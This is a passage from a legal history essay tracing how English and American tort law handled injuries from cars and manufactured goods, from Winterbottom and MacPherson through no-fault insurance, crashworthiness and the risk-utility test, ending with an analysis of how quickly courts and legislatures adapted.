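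In *Wing v. London General Omnibus Company* (1908), the Court of Appeal had to decide whether the same rule covered motor buses. The plaintiff was travelling on a bus at about 5 miles an hour when it skidded on a greasy road and hit an electric lamp post. She hurt her foot getting out. Her lawyers argued that the driver had been negligent and that the company was liable for putting a machine on the road that it knew tended to skid in the wet. The jury accepted the second argument, but the trial judge overrode the verdict.

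All the appeal judges agreed that strict liability did not apply, and a majority found too little evidence of negligence. They reasoned that every vehicle has defects, and that although motor buses skidded, they had better brakes than horse buses and no horses to bolt or fall. They added that it was not their job to decide which kind of bus was safer.

This answered the claim that motor buses were unusually dangerous, but not Bramwell's argument in *Powell* that a machine's profits should cover the damage it does. Skids were a known risk of the business, and a company could spread the cost of the damage across its fares. The passenger could have done almost nothing to prevent a skid.

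In *Phillips v. Britannia Hygienic Laundry* (1923), another plaintiff tried to get round *Wing* by relying on safety regulations. An axle on the laundry's lorry broke, and a wheel came off and damaged the plaintiff's vehicle. The axle's dangerous defect breached the regulations on the condition of vehicles, but the laundry had recently paid a competent firm to overhaul the lorry. The Court of Appeal held that the regulations created a duty to the public, which the state enforced through fines, and gave injured individuals no right to damages.

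A factory worker hurt by an unfenced machine could sue for breach of a safety statute and win without proving negligence, but a motorist hit by a stray wheel could not. Since *Phillips*, people hurt on English roads have generally had to prove negligence. In 1926, the first year with national figures, road accidents killed 4,886 people.

### A rule for drivers at level crossings

Under negligence law, juries decided what careful driving required, one accident at a time. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes had argued since *The Common Law* that judges should gradually turn such decisions into fixed rules. He tried to set one for drivers at railway crossings in a case about a man killed by a train.

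Nathan Goodman was driving a truck towards a crossing he knew well. According to LexPlug's summary, a building hid the line until he was about twenty feet from the first rail, and he had slowed to five or six miles an hour. Casebriefs, a study aid for law students, puts the train's speed at sixty or more. At six miles an hour, Goodman would have covered the last twenty feet in a little over two seconds, while the train covered about 200 feet.

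In *Baltimore & Ohio R. Co. v. Goodman* (1927), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed a jury verdict for the widow of a driver killed by a train at a crossing. Holmes wrote that a driver who relies on not hearing a train takes the risk that one is coming, and that drivers who cannot otherwise be sure no train is dangerously near must stop and get out to look. He thought judges should set a standard this clear themselves rather than leave it to juries. A driver who broke the rule was contributorily negligent and recovered nothing.

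Less than seven years later the Court heard the case of John Pokora, an ice dealer in Springfield, Illinois. He came to a crossing with four tracks, where boxcars standing on the first hid the main line beyond it. He stopped, looked as far as he could and listened. Hearing no bell or whistle, he drove slowly forward, and a passenger train travelling at 25 to 30 miles an hour hit him on the second track. The lower courts applied *Goodman* and ruled against him without letting the jury decide.

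In *Pokora v. Wabash Railway Co.* (1934), Justice Benjamin Cardozo explained why getting out of the truck to look might not have helped. To see past the boxcars, Pokora would have had to walk almost to the main line and then return to his truck. If he took 20 seconds to get back and start moving, and another 10 to clear the main line, a train at 30 miles an hour would have covered a quarter of a mile in that time. Unless Pokora could see at least that far, he could not have known that it was safe to cross, even if the track looked empty.

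He also had nowhere good to leave the truck. If he left it on the first track, a locomotive might push the boxcars into it. If he left it at the kerb, he would have further to walk, and what he had seen would be even more out of date by the time he drove across. He might have been safer driving slowly ahead and listening, which is what he did.

Cardozo limited *Goodman* and sent Pokora's case back for a jury to decide whether he had been careful enough. He observed that drivers hardly ever got out to look, and warned judges to be especially cautious about making fixed rules when there was no established practice behind them. Holmes's own theory required fixed rules to be based on experience of such practice, but his rule in *Goodman* did not reflect what careful drivers did. The rule had not spread widely either. State courts could ignore it because it was a pre-*Erie* ruling on general common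 law, and Cardozo noted that their support for it had wavered.

### Passengers who could not sue

Legislatures made a different kind of fixed rule for passengers who accepted free rides. In 1927 Connecticut passed one of the first guest statutes, which barred these passengers from suing the driver for ordinary negligence. More than twenty other states passed similar laws over the next dozen years. A guest could recover only if the driver had done something worse, such as driving recklessly or, in many states, driving drunk.

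Under a guest statute, a driver who carelessly turns in front of a truck is liable to an injured pedestrian or paying passenger, but not to a friend riding for free. Supporters said it was ungrateful to sue a host, and they feared that friends would invent stories of carelessness to collect from the driver's insurer. Insurers also lobbied for the laws. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld Connecticut's statute in 1929, but the state repealed it eight years later.

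California's highest court struck down the state's guest statute in *Brown v. Merlo* (1973), ruling that it denied guests equal protection of the law. The spread of insurance had helped to produce guest statutes, but it later weakened the case for them, because suing an insured host cost him little and was no longer obviously ungrateful. The court also found that the risk of fraud did not justify barring the claims of honest guests. Courts in several other states followed California, while some upheld their own statutes, and legislatures repealed many of the rest. Alabama's survived into the twenty-first century.

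### Who had insurance

About 33,000 Americans died in car accidents in 1930, and the fatality rate rose by 500% between 1913 and 1931. Gifford points out that cars differed from railways because ordinary people owned them. A railway could usually pay damages, but few motorists could pay them out of their own money, and in 1929 only 27% of registered cars had liability insurance.

In a 1932 report usually called the Columbia plan, a committee of judges, lawyers and law professors, working with two sociologists, compared what accident victims received when the car was insured and when it was not. Victims who were permanently disabled received nothing in 4% of the cases involving insured cars and 79% of those involving uninsured cars. If insured cars had caused 27% of these injuries, about 59% of the victims would have received nothing. When someone died, the payment covered at least the medical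 and funeral costs in 77% of insured cases but only 7% of uninsured ones.

The committee proposed replacing negligence with a no-fault scheme like workers' compensation. One reason was that it was hard to prove what had happened in a collision. Another was that a small lapse of attention at the wheel could kill someone, so the seriousness of an injury was a poor measure of how badly anyone had driven.

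No American state adopted the plan at the time. By 1935, 29 jurisdictions had passed financial responsibility laws, which made motorists either buy insurance or prove they could pay a claim. Massachusetts had already made insurance compulsory in 1927, and Parliament did so for Britain in 1930. By 2018, every American state but one required it. These laws kept negligence as the basis for liability and made it more likely that a successful plaintiff would be paid. In practice, they also limited most awards, because few motorists could pay much more than their insurance covered.

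### No-fault insurance and its costs

American legislatures turned to no-fault insurance only after two law professors, Robert Keeton and Jeffrey O'Connell, published a new version of it in 1965. Under their plan, drivers bought insurance that covered the medical bills and lost wages of the people in their own car, and of any pedestrian they hit, up to a fairly low limit. It paid nothing for pain, but victims could still sue for that if their injuries were serious enough or their medical bills passed a set threshold.

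A driver who carelessly hits a tree and runs up $1,500 in medical bills and $1,000 in lost wages recovers nothing under negligence law. Under no-fault, the driver's own insurer pays the $2,500. More than two dozen states had adopted some form of no-fault by 1976, though a few added no-fault benefits without changing the right to sue. According to Gifford, no other state had adopted no-fault by 2018, and several had repealed their laws.

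Supporters of no-fault insurance had promised lower premiums, but premiums turned out higher than they expected. A 2010 RAND Corporation study, summarised by Gifford, attributed this mainly to medical costs. Victims in no-fault states claimed for more treatment, especially from chiropractors and physical therapists. No-fault insurance, unlike liability insurance, also normally paid before the victim's health insurance did.

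The thresholds gave people another reason to seek treatment. Suppose a state allows suits for pain only once medical bills exceed $2,000, and a victim with $1,800 in bills could win $6,000 for pain if allowed to sue. Another $300 of treatment would make the victim eligible. Insurers would then pay for the extra treatment and might also have to pay for the pain that no-fault was supposed to exclude. RAND found that insurers in no-fault states eventually paid about the same share of victims' losses from pain and similar harm as insurers elsewhere.

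Some of the extra cost paid for benefits. No-fault compensated a larger share of injured people, paid them faster and left them more satisfied. Higher premiums show that no-fault failed to deliver the savings its supporters had promised, but not that it was worse value.

Florida shows how hard no-fault systems can be to adjust or remove. Insurance Business, a trade publication, reports that the state's $10,000 limit on no-fault benefits has not changed since 1979, although prices have more than quadrupled. The legislature voted to repeal the system in 2021, but the governor vetoed the bill. Another repeal bill died in committee in March 2026, according to the legislative tracker LegiScan.

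### How insurers settled claims

States that kept negligence also changed how they compensated victims, without changing the law. Car accidents produce most American tort claims and about three quarters of the compensation paid, and insurers settle nearly all of the routine claims. In *Settled Out of Court* (1970), the sociologist H. Laurence Ross examined how insurance adjusters, who negotiate these settlements, decided what to pay.

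Ross found that adjusters seldom asked whether a driver had used reasonable care in all the circumstances. They wanted to close files quickly, so they looked mainly at whether either driver had broken a traffic law, which was easier to establish. The large majority of claimants who could prove a financial loss received something, usually at least their medical expenses. Negotiators often set the total at a multiple of the medical bills, commonly three. At that multiple, a claimant with $1,000 in bills would settle for $3,000, although a jury that thought the claimant partly to blame might have awarded nothing under contributory negligence.

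Later research describes what Nora Engstrom, a law professor, calls "settlement mills", law firms that advertise heavily, take on large numbers of car accident claims with little checking, and sometimes settle weak claims in a package with stronger ones. Gifford concludes that routine car claims now work more like workers' compensation than like negligence. The comparison fits small claims best. Someone with catastrophic injuries may have losses far above the driver's insurance limit, and can often recover more only by proving that another defendant, such as an employer or the car's manufacturer, is also liable.

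## Car makers and defective products, 1842–1998

A car manufacturer can usually afford to pay for catastrophic injuries, but a motorist who sued one in 1900 faced the objection that the two had no contract, however badly the car was built. Motorists generally bought from dealers, and an English case about a mail coach seemed to make a direct contract between the parties, which lawyers call privity, a condition of suing.

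A man named Wright had agreed with the Postmaster-General to supply the coach and keep it in repair. Other contractors provided the horses and hired the driver, Winterbottom. Winterbottom claimed that the coach had hidden defects and broke down on 8 August 1840 on the way to Holyhead. He fell from his seat and never walked properly again.

The judges in *Winterbottom v. Wright* (1842) assumed that Winterbottom's allegations were true and still ruled for Wright. Wright's lawyer had argued that if the driver could sue, every victim of a recent railway accident at Versailles could sue the maker of the broken axle. Lord Abinger, who had rejected Priestley's claim against the butcher five years earlier, feared "an infinity of actions" from passengers and even passers-by. He also thought it unfair to reopen a contract after the supplier had satisfied his customer and settled the accounts. He accepted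 that Winterbottom might have no remedy against anyone.

### Belladonna in a dandelion jar

Ten years later, New York's highest court allowed a claim without privity. A drug dealer named Winchester had sold a jar of belladonna, a deadly poison, labelled as dandelion extract. It passed through two druggists before Mary Ann Thomas's husband bought some for her. She became dangerously ill but recovered, and a jury awarded $800, according to the Historical Society of the New York Courts.

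Chief Judge Ruggles upheld the award in *Thomas v. Winchester* (1852) because the false label had put human life in "imminent danger". Winchester had sold the jar to a dealer, who was unlikely to swallow the contents himself, so the danger fell almost entirely on people who got the jar later. Ruggles contrasted this with a badly built wagon. If the builder sells the wagon and the buyer resells it to someone who hires it out, the person who hires it cannot sue the builder when it overturns.

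Scholars disagree about how far privity protected American manufacturers. Most histories treat it as the general rule and *Thomas* as an exception. Lahav (2023), in *A Revisionist History of Products Liability*, argues that the general rule was negligence, and that judges routinely let people sue over medicine, food and clothing they had not bought from the maker. She found 110 state cases before 1916 that mentioned *Winterbottom*, only 25 of which involved products. By her account, judges let the claim proceed in 14 of those 25 and applied privity in 11.

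Those numbers show that privity was far from an absolute bar to suing, but they are also close to an even split. One of her 14 is a 1903 ruling for a worker hurt by a threshing machine, in which the judge also said that someone who builds a bridge or a car cannot ordinarily foresee injury to anyone but its owner. That reasoning would have been little help to a motorist. Kentucky's highest court let a woman sue a car maker in 1911, but in 1915 a federal appeals court in New York threw out a claim against Cadillac over a wheel with rotten spokes.

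### MacPherson's wheel

In 1909 Buick sold a Model 10 runabout to Close Brothers, dealers in Schenectady, New York. Donald MacPherson bought it and was driving it by the summer of 1910. On 25 July 1911 he was taking a sick man to hospital in Saratoga Springs when he heard a smash and saw the left rear of the car sinking. All twelve spokes of the wheel had broken. The car hit a telephone pole and swung round, and MacPherson ended up under the rear axle. Justice Betts (1912), who heard the first appeal, put his speed at just under 15 miles an hour.

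Buick had bought the wheel from the Imperial Wheel Company, a reputable firm that had supplied it with 80,000 other wheels. MacPherson's witnesses said that the spokes were brittle, inferior hickory and that ordinary tests would have revealed this. Buick had not tested the spokes. The first trial judge dismissed the claim, Betts and his colleagues ordered a new trial, and MacPherson won it. Buick then appealed to New York's highest court.

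In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), Judge Benjamin Cardozo reasoned from earlier cases instead of announcing that he was abolishing privity. He began with *Thomas*, where he said the poison seller had been liable because anyone could foresee the danger. He then cited later New York cases that had applied the same principle to a painter's scaffold, a coffee urn and bottles of fizzy water, which are not made to injure people and are dangerous only if badly made.

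Cardozo concluded that a manufacturer must take care if a product is reasonably certain to endanger "life and limb" when negligently made, and if the manufacturer knows that people other than the buyer will use it without testing it again. Buick designed the car to go 50 miles an hour and gave it three seats. Under the privity rule, Buick had to protect only the dealer who bought the car from it, and Cardozo observed that the dealer was the one person almost certain not to use it.

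Buick urged a narrow reading of *Thomas*, under which the exception covered only things that are dangerous even when well made, such as poisons and explosives. Cardozo changed the test to whether the thing would be dangerous if badly made, and nearly every machine would be. William Prosser later wrote that Cardozo had "buried the general rule under the exception".

Chief Judge Bartlett dissented. He put MacPherson's speed at eight miles an hour and said that a weak wheel was no more dangerous on a car at that speed than on a carriage. Bartlett had a good point about precedent, since Ruggles had used a badly built wagon to illustrate what the exception did not cover. Cardozo answered that some of the old illustrations might no longer hold, and that precedents from "the days of travel by stage coach" did not fit modern travel.

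Cardozo did not decide whether a component maker, such as Imperial, would also be liable. MacPherson still had to prove negligence, and he could because a simple test would have exposed the bad wood.

### Fifty years to Mississippi

Prosser wrote that *MacPherson* "swept the country". The Cadillac case partly supports this. After the 1915 appeal, a second trial judge found that Cadillac had been negligent and put the damages at $10,000, but dismissed the claim because the appeal court had required privity. In 1919 the same appeal court reversed its position, citing *MacPherson*, and the plaintiff won.

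Progress was slower elsewhere, even in Cardozo's own state. *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* (Van Detta, 2026) traces how New York's intermediate courts struggled with Cardozo's decision for about thirty years. Van Detta suggests that Cardozo partly caused the trouble by presenting a large change as a small one. As late as 1954, a federal judge in New York complained that his colleagues still asked whether a baby's bath was "inherently dangerous". Massachusetts abandoned privity in 1946, in a case about perfume that burned a customer's face.

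Mississippi's highest court refused to follow the trend in 1928, when the family of a man killed in a Ford truck sued the company. In 1957 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit, applying Mississippi law, declined to assume that the state's judges would still rule the same way. The Mississippi court changed the rule in *State Stove Mfg. Co. v. Hodges* (1966), after a water heater exploded and destroyed a family's house. Chief Justice Ethridge wrote that every other state had already abandoned the privity requirement. He may have overstated this, because in 1982, according to Justice Roberts's opinion, two plaintiffs were still asking Maine's highest court to re-examine it.

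Britain changed its law later than New York, but in a single case. In 1928 May Donoghue drank ginger beer in a café in Paisley, Scotland. She said the opaque bottle contained a decomposed snail. She had no contract even with the café, because a friend had bought the drink. In *Donoghue v. Stevenson* (1932), the House of Lords held by three votes to two that a manufacturer owes a duty of care to the eventual consumer if nobody is likely to inspect the product in between.

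The Lords disagreed about what the 1842 judges had decided. Lord Buckmaster, dissenting in *M'Alister or Donoghue (Pauper) v Stevenson*, thought the coach case "closely applicable" and saw nothing special about a coach. Lord Atkin replied that Winterbottom, the driver, had based his claim on Wright's contract with the Postmaster-General, which could not create a duty to him. On this reading, nobody in 1842 had asked whether a careless manufacturer might owe a duty independent of any contract. Atkin also cited Cardozo with approval. Atkin's reading is more careful, but for ninety years many lawyers had read the case as Buckmaster did.

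### From negligence to strict liability

Injured consumers could now sue the manufacturer, but they still had to show that it had been careless. This was difficult if the evidence was inside a distant factory, or if the accident had destroyed it.

Gladys Escola, a waitress in California, was putting Coca-Cola bottles in a refrigerator when one exploded in her hand. The majority in *Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling Co.* (1944) let the jury infer negligence through res ipsa loquitur. Justice Roger Traynor agreed that she should win but wanted to drop the negligence requirement. As Gifford recounts, Traynor argued that mass production had left consumers unable to investigate products themselves, and that manufacturers were better placed to prevent defects. A manufacturer could also insure against injuries and spread the cost through its prices. If a bottler sells 10 million bottles a year and they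 cause 20 injuries costing $5,000 each, it can cover the $100,000 by adding one cent to the price of each bottle, while an injured waitress might lose most of a year's income.

No other judge joined his opinion, and the next major step came from contract law. In May 1955 Claus Henningsen bought a new Plymouth as a gift for his wife, Helen. Ten days after delivery, she was driving at about 20 miles an hour when she heard a crack, the steering wheel spun in her hands and the car hit a wall. The car was too badly damaged for anyone to tell what had gone wrong with the steering, and the trial judge dismissed the negligence claim.

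New Jersey's highest court ruled for the driver in *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors* (1960). It held that a car comes with an implied warranty, a promise imposed by law that the car is reasonably fit for use, and that this warranty protects the people who drive the car as well as its buyer. The judges refused to enforce a term in the sales form that limited the manufacturer's obligation to replacing faulty parts, partly because companies making more than 90% of American cars used the same form and buyers could not bargain over it.

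Warranty law had its own technical rules, however, and one of them gave Traynor the chance to adopt strict liability in tort. William Greenman was using a home power tool as a lathe when a piece of wood flew out and hit him on the forehead. The manufacturer argued that he had waited too long to notify it of a breach of warranty. Traynor, now writing for a unanimous court in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), held that late notice would not bar the claim, because a manufacturer is strictly liable in tort if it sells a product that it knows people will use without inspecting for defects and a defect injures someone.

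The American Law Institute included a similar rule in section 402A of its second *Restatement of Torts*, published in 1965 with Prosser as the main drafter. It makes a commercial seller liable for "any product in a defective condition unreasonably dangerous" to the user, even if the seller took all possible care and had no contract with the victim. The drafters had physical goods in mind, and courts would later have to decide whether software counts as a product. Mississippi adopted strict liability in the same 1966 opinion that ended the state's privity requirement. Maine's highest court held in *McNally v. Nicholson Manufacturing Company* (1973) that section 402A was not yet part of the state's law, but the state then adopted the rule by statute. By the mid-1980s, according to Gifford, at least 46 states had adopted strict liability or an equivalent rule.

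### Should a car protect people in a crash?

Many car designs make injuries worse in accidents they did not cause, unlike a broken wheel, which causes the accident itself. Courts at first disagreed about whether manufacturers had any duty to make such designs safer.

*Evans v. General Motors* (1966) concerned a driver who was killed when another car struck the side of his Chevrolet station wagon and it collapsed inwards. His widow blamed its X-shaped frame, which had no side rails, unlike the frames of some competing cars. The federal appeal court in Chicago dismissed her claim by two votes to one. The majority accepted that General Motors could foresee collisions but said that colliding was not a car's intended purpose. It added that the company also knew people sometimes drove into water, but nobody thought it had to fit cars with pontoons.

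Two years later the federal appeal court in St. Louis took the opposite view in *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968). A head-on collision had pushed the steering shaft of a Chevrolet Corvair back into the driver's head. The judges reasoned that collisions are a frequent and inevitable result of normal driving. A manufacturer must therefore use reasonable care to design a car that does not expose people to unreasonable danger in a collision. Lawyers call this rule the crashworthiness doctrine.

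*Larsen* made the manufacturer liable only for the additional harm. If the driver would have broken a rib in any well-designed car, the manufacturer pays for the head injury but not for the rib. Separating the additional harm from the rest can be hard when a single impact kills someone. Most courts followed *Larsen*, and the Chicago court abandoned *Evans* in 1977.

The pontoon comparison was weak because few cars end up in water, while a large share are in a serious collision at some point. But the *Evans* majority had identified a real problem, because no car can protect people in every crash. Once judges accepted *Larsen*, they needed a way to decide how much protection was enough.

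### One fuel tank under two tests

Lawyers distinguish three types of defect. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, as MacPherson's wheel did. It has a design defect if the intended design is unreasonably dangerous, as Mrs. Evans said of the Chevrolet's frame. It has a warning defect if the seller did not provide reasonable instructions or warnings that would have reduced a foreseeable risk.

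Manufacturing defects are usually the easiest to identify, because a court can compare the item with the company's own plans. A court has no such standard for judging the design itself. Suppose a company sells 500,000 cars with the fuel tank close to the rear bumper. In some rear-end collisions at 40 miles an hour, the tank bursts and burns people who would otherwise have escaped serious injury. A steel shield costing $30 per car, or $15 million in total, would prevent 20 of these injuries. The average loss per injury is $1 million, so the shield would prevent $20 million in losses.

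Early courts mostly used the consumer-expectations test, under which a product was defective if it was more dangerous than an ordinary buyer would expect. Jurors know that a car should not catch fire after a gentle bump in a car park, but they probably have no definite idea of what its fuel tank should withstand at 40 miles an hour. Oregon's highest court faced this problem in 1967, in a case about a truck that had hit a rock five or six inches high at highway speed. The court thought jurors could only guess how much damage a buyer would expect.

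The test can also favour manufacturers. People who buy a convertible know it has no roof to protect them if it rolls over, so they may lose under this test even if a cheap roll bar would have saved them.

From the mid-1970s courts moved towards the risk-utility test, which compares the harm that a safer design would prevent with that design's cost and other disadvantages. The tank is defective under this test because a shield costing $15 million would prevent $20 million of harm. The tank would pass without the shield if adding it made leaks in rollovers more likely and so caused eight new injuries of the same severity. The shield would then reduce harm by only $12 million, which is less than its cost.

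This is essentially Learned Hand's test for negligence, applied to a product instead of a person's conduct. The Institute adopted a version of it in the third *Restatement*'s volume on products liability (1998), which generally requires the plaintiff to prove that a "reasonable alternative design" was available. In the fuel-tank case, the plaintiff would have to propose the shield and show that it would have worked, usually with an engineer's help. Someone with $40,000 in injuries may not find a lawyer willing to spend that much on experts.

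Not all states accepted this. Connecticut's highest court refused in 1997 to require an alternative design in every case. California lets plaintiffs rely on consumer expectations when ordinary experience is enough to judge the design. In other cases, under a 1978 decision, the plaintiff must show only that the design caused the injury, and the manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. If the evidence about the shield is evenly balanced, the plaintiff wins in California but loses under the third *Restatement*.

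### What the manufacturer could have known

Suppose instead that the tank was made of a new plastic that becomes brittle after ten years, and that no scientist could have discovered this when the company sold the car. In the 1960s the scholars John Wade and Page Keeton each proposed treating the manufacturer as if it had known of the danger. A court would ask whether a reasonable company with that knowledge would have sold the car. The company could therefore be liable even though it had not been careless.

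In 1982, New Jersey's highest court held asbestos companies liable for failing to warn of dangers that they said nobody could have known about. Two years later, in a case about a drug, the same court judged the manufacturer by what could have been known when it distributed the product. Most states have taken the second approach and allow some form of "state of the art" defence, which limits liability according to the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. In some states this defence defeats the claim completely, while in others the jury takes it into account.

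The third *Restatement* reaches much the same result without a separate defence. It treats a design as defective only if a safer alternative was technically feasible and practical, and it requires warnings only about foreseeable risks. But it keeps strict liability for manufacturing defects.

Legislatures also began cutting back liability in the 1980s. Idaho limited claims to a product's "useful safe life", usually ten years, and Delaware protected shops that sold goods in sealed containers. Maryland capped damages for pain and similar losses at $500,000 in 1994, with small annual increases.

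### How much strict liability changed

Gifford concludes that, for design and warning defects, the product liability revolution was "largely a faux revolution". Judges had announced strict liability but ended up asking whether the manufacturer had behaved reasonably. These two kinds of defect make up most product litigation. In a 1985 study of claims above $100,000, most concerned design. Gary Schwartz argued that even for manufacturing defects, strict liability seldom changed the result, because a badly made product usually means somebody in the factory was careless.

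Others point to the growth in litigation. Product liability cases in the federal courts rose from 2,393 in 1975 to 14,145 in 1987, though asbestos accounted for much of that increase. The economist and lawyer Joanna Shepherd notes that many more claims went to state courts. But we cannot tell from the number of filings whether plaintiffs would have lost under negligence. Theodore Eisenberg and James Henderson found that the number of new cases and plaintiffs' success rate both fell during the 1980s, which suggests judges had begun to narrow liability well before the third *Restatement*.

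Individual cases are better evidence that the rule mattered. Helen Henningsen lost her negligence claim before the case reached the jury, and she won only because she no longer had to prove carelessness. Strict liability also applies to a shop that sells a sealed bottle it could not have inspected. Schwartz may be right that most defective bottles result from carelessness, but proving it can cost more than the victim would recover in damages.

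Two of the largest changes for car makers came from negligence law. *MacPherson* exposed them to suits by motorists, and *Larsen* made them answer for injuries in crashes they had not caused. In 1952, more than a decade before section 402A, a federal judge in New York let a jury consider whether a forklift's design was negligent. Gifford's description therefore fits the use of the strict liability label for design claims better than it fits the expansion of manufacturers' liability as a whole. He himself calls *MacPherson* a dramatic change. In 1900 a motorist with a badly designed car would have struggled even to bring a claim against its maker, but by 1998 the main difficulty was proving that a better design had been available.

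## How long the changes took, and what drove them

Lawyers disagree about how quickly tort law absorbs new machines. Peck writes in *The Coming Connected-Products Liability Revolution* that tort law changes faster than any other area of law when technology creates new wrongs, and gives railways and cars as examples. Sellwood (2017) concludes in *The Road to Autonomy* that technology outpaced the law on cars, because horse-and-buggy rules governed them for decades. The dates can support either view, because the answer depends heavily on where one starts counting.

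| What the interval measures | From | To | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ruling: railway fires in England | Liverpool and Manchester Railway opens (1830) | First reported spark case (1841) | 11 |
| First ruling: American cars | West's steam car frightens a horse (1898) | *Nason v. West* (1900) | 2 |
| Settled rule: English railway passengers | Liverpool and Manchester Railway opens (1830) | *Readhead* (1869) | 39 |
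| Settled rule: careless car makers in New York | *Nason* (1900) | *MacPherson* (1916) | 16 |
| Settled rule: car designs that worsen injuries | *Nason* (1900) | *Larsen* (1968) | 68 |
| General adoption: careless makers across the United States | *Nason* (1900) | Mississippi drops privity (1966) | 66 |
| Life of an old rule: privity in New York | *Winterbottom* (1842) | *MacPherson* (1916) | 74 |
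| Life of an old rule: privity in Britain | *Winterbottom* (1842) | *Donoghue* (1932) | 90 |
| Life of an old rule: fellow servants on interstate American railways | *Farwell* (1842) | Federal Employers' Liability Act (1908) | 66 |
| Life of an old rule: common employment in England | *Priestley* (1837) | Abolition by Parliament (1948) | 111 |
| Life of an old rule: stop and look at crossings | *Goodman* (1927) | *Pokora* (1934) | 7 |

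Each figure is the difference between two calendar years, so it can be off by almost a year. The stop-and-look rule, for example, actually lasted a little over six years.

New York's highest court dropped the privity rule for cars in 1916, five years after MacPherson's crash and 16 years after the first American car suit reached the law reports. The rule was 74 years old by then, but its age is a poor measure of how slowly judges responded to cars, because 58 of those years passed before that first suit. Gifford quotes the legal scholar Jonathan Simon, who writes that the car was still largely a luxury in 1919. Half of American households had one by the end of the 1920s, so New York changed its rule before most people owned a car. Mississippi kept the rule until 1966, when cars had been commonplace for about forty years.

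Most of the 68 years to *Larsen*, seemingly the slowest response to the car, passed before the federal appeal court in either Chicago or St. Louis ruled on the question. The Chicago court rejected this kind of claim only two years before the St. Louis court accepted it in *Larsen*, and the Chicago court changed its position in 1977.

The longest interval in the table, for common employment, is also one of the least certain. If English judges first laid down the rule in 1850, as Stein argues, it lasted 98 years, not 111. The end date also depends on which workers are counted. From 1880, an English engine driver could sue his employer over a signalman's carelessness, so the rule completely barred such a claim for 43 years at most. In America, the 1908 Act helped only interstate railway workers. Mississippi's factory workers had no compensation law until 1948, 106 years after *Farwell*.

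Legislatures rather than judges removed the fellow-servant rule in both countries, which counts against Peck's claim that tort law moves fastest. Massachusetts also passed a statute in 1840 that made railroads pay for fires, twenty years before English judges decided that farmers had to prove negligence against authorised railways. Parliament did not change that English rule until 1905. *Regulatory lags for New Technology*, a set of notes from 2013, estimates a lag of about 30 years for computer hacking and more than five years for high-frequency trading. These estimates are rough, have the same uncertainty about starting dates, and do not show that either courts or legislatures are generally faster.

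### Slow rules and missing claims

A long interval may mean that judges were slow to change a rule, or that few injured people asked them to. With American railways, the negligence rule came before most of the claims. Gifford found only a few reported personal injury opinions in New York, Connecticut and Pennsylvania from 1820 to 1825, but hundreds about railways alone from 1890 to 1896. During the 1890s, railway accidents killed about 6,000 Americans and injured another 40,000 each year.

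Besides the end of the bar on testimony and the spread of contingent fees, Gifford points to liability insurance and specialist lawyers. American insurers began selling cover for employers in the 1880s and soon extended it to injuries to other people. The number of lawyers in New York City grew by 49% in the 1890s, and some injury lawyers paid "runners" to reach accidents quickly and sign up the victims. Gifford accepts that the growing number of accidents helped create both businesses, so it is hard to say how many claims they added. But before they existed, an injured person could have a valid legal claim and little chance of being paid.

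Cars brought claims much faster. In *Changing Rules of Liability in Automobile Accident Litigation*, a 1936 article he wrote as a law student, the future president Richard Nixon recalled that a writer in 1905 had needed only four pages to discuss every reported case on drivers' liability. Sellwood quotes him as saying that by 1936 the subject would have needed an encyclopedia. Yet almost all courts still insisted they were applying the rules of the horse and buggy.

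Nixon thought the law had changed anyway, because judges stretched the old rules to reach the results they wanted. Most judges refused to make owners liable for everyone who borrowed a car. But courts in Texas in 1914 and Washington State in 1922 accepted that owners could be liable for knowingly lending a car to someone too young, inexperienced or reckless to drive it safely. That rule might have given Mrs. Lewis a better argument in 1907, when she sued over the death of her son.

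Changes that judges do not announce are difficult to date. Sharkey notes that common-law courts have expressed fairly dramatic expansions of liability in the language of old precedents. The table does not include these changes, which may have affected more drivers than some of the famous cases did.

Famous cases are unrepresentative in other ways too. Lawyers remember *Winterbottom* and *Farwell* partly because their rules lasted so long and then fell. A rule that judges adjust slightly every few years may have no famous decision that began or ended it. Even the privity rule was weaker than its 74 years suggest, since Lahav found that judges often let people sue despite it.

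The table also omits rules that are still in force. Florida has held car owners liable for harm caused by borrowers since 1920, and people injured by motor vehicles in England have generally had to prove negligence since at least 1908. Including these rules would raise the average interval, while including the many small adjustments would lower it. An average of the eleven figures would therefore be a poor guide to how long courts usually take.

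### Gifford's four factors

Gifford uses four factors (the number of injuries, their severity, the difficulty of proof and the technology's usefulness) to explain whether negligence, strict liability or no-fault compensation follows. The first three determine what an industry has to pay:

total liability = number of paid claims × average payment.

More injuries mean more claims, and worse injuries mean larger payments. Difficulty of proof reduces the number of claims that succeed.

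| Technology | Number of injuries | Severity | Difficulty of proof | Usefulness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railways | Higher | Higher | Higher | High | Negligence |
| Factories | Higher | Higher | Higher | High | No-fault compensation |
| Cars | Much higher | Mixed | High for the sums involved | High | No-fault in some states, routine settlements elsewhere |
| Mass-produced goods | Higher | Higher | Much higher | High | Strict liability, then a partial return to negligence |

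On Gifford's account, judges in the railway era gave most weight to the technology's usefulness. In factories, the difficulty of proving carelessness mattered more, and employers wanted a limit on what they might have to pay. Most car claims were small, and insurance policies capped the large ones, so it was often not worth arguing about fault. For mass-produced goods, the difficulty of proof mattered most until about the 1980s, when courts and especially legislatures began to worry that liability was driving useful products off the market.

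The factors are the same for railways and factories, but the results differ. Gifford calls weighing them "inherently a political choice", which is probably right but leaves much of the explanation outside his model. By 1911 workers had unions, and many employers expected courts and legislatures to abolish the fellow-servant rule. The two changes also needed different institutions, because judges could adopt negligence for railways but could not have set up a compensation scheme for factories.

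Gifford also admits that the first two factors can push the law in either direction. Suppose an industry injures 1,000 people a year, each of whom loses $50,000, and only one in five can prove negligence. The industry pays $10 million and the victims bear the other $40 million. If the number of injuries doubles, the victims bear $80 million, which strengthens the case for strict liability. But strict liability would then cost the industry $100 million, up from $50 million before the increase, which strengthens the case against it. Doubling the loss per victim would have the same effect.

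Of the other two factors, difficulty of proof is a reason to make claims easier, and usefulness is a reason to keep them hard. For a new machine that is dangerous, complicated and useful, the model therefore allows any of the three results, unless somebody can say in advance how much weight each factor will get. So the model explains past results more easily than it predicts new ones.

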